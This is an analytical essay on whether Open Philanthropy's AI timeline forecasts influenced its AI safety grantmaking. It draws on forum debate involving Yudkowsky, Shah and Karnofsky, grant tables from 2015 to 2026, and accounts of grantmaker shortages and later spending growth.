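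If the commenter remembers correctly, the foundation was hearing shorter timelines than it published, which weakens the claim that a 30-year median controlled its decisions. But the account also supports Yudkowsky's complaint about which views the foundation promoted, because a researcher reading only the public reports in 2020 couldn't have known that people close to the foundation took much earlier dates seriously.

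A cynic might likewise suspect the foundation of holding back Tom Davidson's model, the faster successor to Cotra's, because it came out about two months after ChatGPT, when short timelines had become respectable. A commenter who was heavily involved in the engineering said that the basic model and argument were in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson spent the next year adding features, answering feedback and checking the results, and the report was more or less final well before ChatGPT.

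Shah thought the cynic was wrong because no large, broken organisation could move as fast as the cynic's account required. If the foundation had been such an organisation and had suppressed the report, its leaders would have had to notice within two months that people no longer scoffed at short timelines, change their strategy and tell the rest of the organisation. Somebody lower down would then have had to remember the report, polish it and get it past the communications staff.

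This makes suppression unlikely, and it shows that somebody at the foundation was working seriously on faster scenarios before ChatGPT. It doesn't explain why Cotra's slower forecast came out as a draft with a request for comments, while Davidson's faster one stayed out of public view for about a year. Shah attributed the delay to the foundation's normal process, which took more than a year and ended with a slow round of expert review. That may well be the full explanation, but for most of 2022 outsiders could read only the slower model.

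Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that the foundation had no single view of the danger either. He described his own view since 2010 in words close to Yudkowsky's slogan that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. In another comment, he wrote that several junior grantmakers on his team had "moved tons of money" in their first 18 months, so someone with a grim view of the risk was managing people who made large grants. If any of this happened before ChatGPT, it comes close to meeting Yudkowsky's test, but Muehlhauser doesn't say when it happened, and he was describing his view of the danger, not of when it would arrive.

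### Looks, prizes and superforecasters

Owen Cotton-Barratt told Yudkowsky that the two reports had looked like earnest attempts to work something out and open the reasoning to criticism. Yudkowsky agreed that the foundation's staff were earnest, but he thought they had let their beliefs about timelines be influenced by what their funders and friends liked. He thought this happened because such influence is hard to avoid and the staff didn't know that.

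He blamed the foundation for sponsoring and citing Cotra's work more than he blamed her for writing it. He said he probably wouldn't have objected if the foundation had labelled the estimate as obviously wrong but perhaps worth building on. The report carried plenty of warnings, though none that blunt. One commenter added that its footnotes mentioned respected advisers with shorter timelines, and asked whether an organisation could really be hopelessly broken if its forecaster had corrected herself within two years.

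Yudkowsky also worried about the incentives of people seeking funding. When asked how a funder's attitude could spoil the work of earnest researchers, he answered that the funder chooses whom to pay and that the researchers know implicitly where their money comes from. He couldn't say how much each effect contributed.

While Shah was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, he asked someone from Open Philanthropy about one of their beliefs. The person declined to answer because they didn't want grantees to fit their work to it. Shah found this frustrating and argued that he and his colleagues had strong opinions of their own. The refusal is hard to reconcile with staff telling MIRI which premises to address, unless staff members followed different rules from one another or changed their rules over the years.

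Keeping quiet in conversation can't have achieved much once the reports were public, since any applicant could read them. Shah accepted that researchers might have conformed anyway. He also remembered a lot of deference to the foundation's views in some communities, but attributed it more to the staff's reputation as good thinkers than to their money. He compared it with the deference that LessWrong's users show to Yudkowsky, and thought both groups underestimated how much deference there was. The reason for deferring may not matter much to a researcher, since someone who adopted a 30-year median out of respect would have chosen the same projects as someone who adopted it to win a grant.

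As an example of a distorted result, Yudkowsky cited a group of superforecasters who, he said, gave AI only a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter doubted the figure, having found at least 5% in the published results of the 2022 forecasting tournament. The same commenter pointed out that if the superforecasters had been trying to agree with Open Philanthropy, their supposed funder, they would have expected much faster progress. They expected the most expensive training run of 2050 to cost $300 million, while Cotra had predicted $1 billion for 2025.

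Yudkowsky replied that Open Philanthropy might have wanted disagreement, provided it favoured longer timelines and lower risk. As evidence he cited the foundation's essay contest, which offered prizes for work that might change its views on AI. He said all the money had gone to critics who argued for longer timelines or less danger, and that anyone who understood the organisation could have predicted this.

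Nobody in the thread disputed his account of the winners. If he is right, the result is embarrassing for a foundation whose former head has since moved his own dates much earlier. But the commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy took over the contest only because the FTX Foundation had started it before FTX collapsed, and that the staff hadn't seemed excited by the entries. FTX collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT was released, so Open Philanthropy must have awarded the prizes afterwards, which is too late to count under Yudkowsky's own rule.

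The wider theory is also very hard to test, because if superforecasters are pleasing a funder whether they agree with it or not, almost any result would fit. The commenter noted that one could as easily argue that the foundation would want them to sound more alarmed than itself, to make its own position look moderate. Yudkowsky partly conceded, saying he should put more weight on the possibility that the superforecasters were worse at predicting AI than Open Philanthropy and had delivered "an honest terrible report".

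### Whom to believe

All of this testimony came years later from people who knew how AI had since developed, and most of them had something at stake. Yudkowsky's institute had wanted the foundation's money. Karnofsky was defending his own decisions, and by then he had moved to Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Muehlhauser worked for the foundation, which had also given grants to Shah's old research centre. Long timelines are most likely to have hurt people who never applied, or who gave up on AI safety because they couldn't find a funder, and those people are the least likely to post in a thread like this.

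The defenders admitted things that hurt their side, which makes them easier to trust. Shah conceded the 30-year median, Karnofsky conceded that his forecast may have been bad, and Shlegeris said he had thought Carlsmith's paper silly when it came out. Yudkowsky had asked to be contradicted and made a concession about the superforecasters.

Several of the claims also rest on records from the time, such as the 2016 post, Ord's curves and Karnofsky's statement of August 2022. Most of these show what people believed, and only the 2016 post connects a belief to money. It says that the chance of an early arrival made AI a higher priority. The claim that most of the safety money was aimed at shorter timelines rests only on Shlegeris's impression. Karnofsky's planning for three, five and ten years should have left documents, but he didn't produce any in the thread. The grant records are better evidence,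 though they too have gaps. One commenter searched them for some AI forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt, a former adviser to the foundation, had commissioned, found nothing, and assumed that somebody else had paid. Steinhardt replied that Open Philanthropy had funded the forecasts, probably by paying the forecasting company directly.

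## What Open Philanthropy funded before and after its forecasts shortened

Open Philanthropy published its reasons for many of its grants when it made them, so anyone can check what it was funding before ChatGPT. Most of the money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Around 2015, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the couple gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, and much larger grants followed.

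### Grants from 2015 to 2021

The table sorts the main grants by when a funder could have expected them to produce results, based on each grant's purpose regardless of how it turned out. "Within five years" covers work on existing AI systems and influence over a company that was building them. "A decade or more" covers research that the foundation's advisers thought unlikely to help if TAI came early. "Either" is mostly academic research and training, which can produce papers and graduates within five years but takes much longer to produce senior researchers.

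| Recipient | Grants | Likely payoff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million over three years (March 2017) | Within five years |
| Redwood Research | $9.4 million in four grants (2021) | Within five years |
| Projects chosen from the 2021 call for deep learning research | $16.6 million (April 2022) | Within five years |
| MIRI | $0.5 million (2016), $3.75 million over three years (October 2017), $2.65 million over two (February 2019), $7.7 million over two (February 2020) | A decade or more |
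| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6 million over five years (August 2016), $0.2 million over two (November 2019), $12 million over five (January 2021) | Either |
| Percy Liang's research at Stanford | $1.5 million over three years (2021) | Either |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0.45 million (2020) | Either |
| A student-run summer programme, later called MATS | $0.25 million (2019) | Either |

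These grants total about $90 million, with 62% in the first category, 16% in the second and 22% in the third. The total excludes the foundation's fellowships for doctoral students, which belong under "either", and a $55 million grant in 2019 to set up Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies policy. Adding that grant under "either" would raise the third category to about half of the money and cut the second to 10%.

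Several of these classifications are disputable. The foundation valued its partnership with OpenAI partly because it would help in many possible futures, so that grant could go under "either", which would cut the quick category's share from 62% to 29%. The 2021 call paid for projects of up to two years, but it also drew professors into the field, since nearly all of the 24 recipients listed in Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) were academics. Moving that money too would leave only Redwood's 10% in the quick category.

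Anyone who thinks the students matter more than the papers could instead count all the academic grants as slow, which would bring the slow share to about 38%. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* describes the grant's purpose as expanding research and student training. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*, a copy of the grant record, gives both faster technical progress and a supply of younger researchers as reasons.

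Training sometimes produces researchers sooner than people expect, though. The summer programme began as a side project at Stanford, and its first cohort as MATS had five fellows. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes several cohorts of about 100 people each year, and repeats the programme's report that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. So a grant that looked slow in 2019 was supplying researchers well before 2036.

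Too many cases are debatable to calculate a precise share and compare it with the shares that the allocation rule recommends. But the money that would have helped only if AI came late was probably a small part of the total. Most of it went to MIRI, which the foundation funded for reasons other than expecting AI to come late.

### Reasons that mention timing

Few of Open Philanthropy's published reasons for its grants mention when AI might arrive. *OpenAI General Support* (2017) does so most clearly. The foundation expected AI risk to be disproportionately important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. In that case, it thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that only worked on reducing risk. It also found planning ten or more years ahead very hard, and preferred a close relationship with a leading developer to a bet on one line of research. Karnofsky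 joined OpenAI's board and planned to visit about once a week.

The largest grant in the table, made three years before Cotra's report, was partly a bet on advanced AI arriving soon. It may have been a bad bet. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post by a foundation staff member, said the grant looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. The foundation also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers who advised it, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

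Timing also came up in Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision on MIRI, but in the opposite direction from Yudkowsky's complaint. MIRI's main research was highly theoretical work on how to design reliable agents. Open Philanthropy recorded a strong consensus among its technical advisers that this work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced TAI within 20 years, so it counted the possibility of early TAI against MIRI.

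Open Philanthropy also had doubts about MIRI's research and communication. Its advisers and eight outside academics reviewed five of MIRI's recent results, and the foundation summed up their impression by comparing the whole output to one to three years' work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor. It also complained that MIRI's undiplomatic way of communicating put mainstream researchers off the subject. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers, but settled on $500,000. The foundation had also worried about what a large grant would signal, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's 2025 post remembered and Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* confirms.

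MIRI's funding then grew quickly. An outstanding machine learning researcher praised its work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and the foundation raised its support for MIRI to $3.75 million, although it remained sceptical of the research overall. MIRI (2020) expected the 2020 grant and the rest of the 2019 grant to cover about 60% of its budget for two years. All four grants came before Cotra posted her report, so the published forecast can't have reduced them. If staff later told MIRI to address the report's premises, as Yudkowsky recalls, any resulting loss of funding came after 2020.

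The records of the other grants contain little about timing. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* justifies the grant mainly on the grounds that a university centre would make AI safety easier to study and more respectable. Open Philanthropy wrote one sentence on what Redwood Research does. A committee set the amounts of MIRI's 2019 and 2020 grants, and Open Philanthropy explained the 2020 amount only as the committee's "aggregated judgments". According to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2020)*, the same committee handled the centre's grant, which paid for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc.

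The 2021 call gives only a vague date. Two staff members wrote in it that advanced AI might plausibly do most productive labour more cheaply than people "later this century", and Open Philanthropy warned that this might not represent the view of the whole foundation. The call asked for research on large neural networks and preferred projects of at most two years, which somebody who expected TAI by 2036 would also have wanted, even though "later this century" sounds like a forecast of 2050.

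### Few grantmakers and unspent money

Alexander Berger, the foundation's co-chief executive, said in a 2021 interview that the team working on the long-term future was "significantly underspending its budget because they don't know where to put the money". Berger ran the global health side and was explaining why he found the case for his colleagues' work less convincing, so he may have put it harshly. Cotra made the same point more mildly in 2022, when she revised her forecast.

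Even in 2016, Open Philanthropy had some room to spend more. Stuart Russell, who led the new centre at Berkeley, thought it could use $1.5–2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year, but Open Philanthropy's grant averaged $1.1 million a year. The foundation was also reluctant to supply too much of any organisation's budget, which limits how much a large funder can give in a small field. OpenAI could take $30 million partly because it had plenty of other money.

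The foundation then lost most of the people who chose its technical grants. According to Cotra's 2023 account, Daniel Dewey first led the work, and by about 2020 the team had three people, with a fourth helping half-time. All three left in 2021. Karnofsky handled the bigger grants for a while, including Redwood's, and then moved on.

Cotra took over in the autumn of 2022, shortly after moving her median forecast to 2040, and spent her first months on researchers who had lost their funding when FTX collapsed. In 2023 she was the only person at the foundation working mainly on technical grants, and she put off open calls because she couldn't have kept up with the applications. A researcher with a good proposal could therefore have gone unfunded that year regardless of what anyone at the foundation forecast for 2036.

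Cotra estimated that the foundation had recommended about $25 million in technical grants in 2022 and a similar amount in roughly the first nine months of 2023. The $16.6 million from the 2021 call and the $10.7 million Open Philanthropy gave Redwood in August 2022 would account for all of the 2022 figure. The foundation had therefore initiated most of that year's technical spending before she published her revised forecast.

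Staff numbers don't explain everything. Cotra noted that these totals were considerably larger than those of the previous several years, when the team had more people. This may not hold for 2021, when the grants to Berkeley, Redwood and Stanford came to nearly $23 million. One person can recommend a lot of money by making a few large grants to existing organisations. Funding new organisations takes far more work, and Cotra said the foundation had a higher bar for those, particularly when the founders were young.

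### The relaunched programme

Technical grants began to grow quickly only in 2025. These are the available totals, with Cotra's estimates for the first two years and the foundation's own figures after that:

| Year | Technical AI safety | Technical safety, security and field-building |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About $25 million | |
| 2023 | About $25 million by the autumn | |
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million |
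| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | | Over $1 billion expected |

In early 2025 the foundation announced that it expected to spend about $40 million in five months on technical research. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) differs from the 2021 call in its sense of time:

| | 2021 call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| When AI could do most work | Plausibly "later this century" | Possibly in "just a few years" |
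| Research areas | 4 | 21 |
| Usual length of a project | Up to 2 years | 6 months to 2 years |
| Usual size of a grant | Up to $1 million | $50,000 to $5 million |
| Total | $16.6 million awarded | About $40 million planned |

The kind of work changed much less. In both calls, the foundation sought experiments on existing models, in projects of about the same length. The 2025 call also offered money for slow research, and one of its two main aims was to find safety methods that would still work on AI far more capable than people. The foundation acknowledged that fundamental research can take decades to become useful, but thought there might be enough time for it to help. A reader who sorted the two calls by how soon the research would be useful, without seeing what they said about dates, might well put them in the same category.

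The 2026 figures are from *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a September statement by Coefficient Giving's head of grants in both areas. The foundation committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also made its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

Open Philanthropy's August 2022 grant to Redwood came to about $7 million a year. Its next grant to Redwood was for $5.3 million, about half the previous total, even though staff forecasts had just shortened. In 2026 Redwood received more than $70 million over two years, about five times the 2022 yearly rate, but by then it also had a much stronger record.

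The foundation now openly cites timelines among the reasons for its decisions. Claire Zabel leads a team that plans for TAI arriving within the next few years, while the other AI teams hedge across different dates. Coefficient Giving (2026) wrote in a hiring notice that it had "quite plausibly only a few years" to do an overwhelming amount of work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes how, as the foundation's timelines shortened, staff put more effort into finding founders for projects that nobody had proposed, and closed a call for applications to free the time. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) invites such founders to come forward.

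### Why spending rose

This is consistent with timelines having influenced funding, but other changes in the same years could have had the same effect. Cotra's shorter forecast and ChatGPT both came out in 2022, yet technical grants were still only $46 million in 2024. If shorter forecasts were enough to increase funding, the increase should have come sooner. The shortage of grantmakers is a good explanation for the delay, and Cotra added that the boom in interest had given the few grantmakers there more work.

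To explain 2025, Berger wrote in his letter that the team had seen early that year that more capable AI was making safety experiments practical. Until then, a lack of useful research ideas had been one of the main limits on the work. Afterwards, the limits were funding and talent. This is plausible, because several topics in the 2025 call would have made little sense in 2018. For example, nobody could study how a language model hides its aims during training until there were models that could do so. The foundation could have spent more on such experiments in 2025 even if everyone there still expected TAI in 2050.

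At the start of 2025, Berger had recently become sole chief executive, and the rest of the leadership team had been in their jobs for less than six months. He admitted that he had at first doubted whether AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and that for several years he had half expected progress to slow down. By March 2026 he was struck by how much more accurate people with short timelines had been than he had. The forecast that changed in 2022 was a researcher's, and Berger seems to have changed his mind later, closer to when spending rose. Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith all left the foundation in 2025, before the largest increase in spending.

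The foundation's biosecurity grants, a rough comparison for its AI grants, rose at least fivefold, from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first eight months or so of 2026. The broad AI total is on course to rise about sixfold over the same two years. Biosecurity isn't independent of AI timelines, because faster AI progress makes engineered pandemics more worrying. Still, the similar rise in another field suggests that new managers, quicker procedures and more money to give away explain much of the growth in AI funding. The foundation was also expanding in global health and farm animal welfare in 2026, and it said it was hurrying partly to prepare organisations for a wave of new donors.

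The staff shortage was partly the foundation's own choice. It has since shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. There was no obvious obstacle to working this way in 2021 or 2023, although quick decisions are riskier when nobody has much experience of the field.

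Critics in 2026 still doubted that a lack of grantmakers could leave so much money idle. The staff post claimed that hiring one fewer person usually meant that millions of dollars went unspent for another year. One commenter named five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million, and pointed out that a smaller fund borrows people for a month or two to do the same job. A member of the foundation's staff replied that some of these organisations wanted other donors, that others were waiting for a review, and that giving them more might be useful but not the best use of the money. The last reason concerns the foundation's standards, which hiring more people wouldn't change.

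### Total spending and its division

The biggest difference between the two periods is the amount of money. Longterm Wiki quotes a tally of about $336 million for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024, or 12% of its giving. The foundation expects to commit about three times that in 2026 alone. The two figures probably don't cover the same work, since the foundation's own total for 2024 is half of the eight-year tally, but no plausible correction would eliminate the difference.

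Open Philanthropy was still the largest funder. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), an outside estimate, puts its 2025 giving at about $400 million, compared with $60 million for the next largest funder. Open Philanthropy's share was roughly 70% of the total listed, so few others could make up for what it left unspent.

Under the allocation rule, the large mistake about dates in the earlier example did about as much harm as losing a third of the budget. Cotra thought in 2023 that with more staff her programme could "pretty readily double or more". If she was right, it was spending at most half of what it could have used, and this shortfall did more harm than the large mistake about dates would have.

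A foundation can use unspent money to fund better experiments later, and Tuna and Moskovitz had about $20 billion left by late 2025. But grants made in 2026 can't supply researchers who already have five years of practice. Berger made a similar point about the summer programme, whose first $250,000 mattered because it came early.

The forecast may have contributed to the underspending. A funder that expects TAI in 2050 has less reason to hire quickly, simplify its approvals or lower its standards, and Coefficient Giving now puts shorter timelines first among its reasons for working faster. Yudkowsky's criticism could therefore be right about the size of the budget even if the foundation divided it sensibly between early and late work. The technical programme's slow growth from 2022 to 2024 is evidence against this, since Cotra was running it herself by then.
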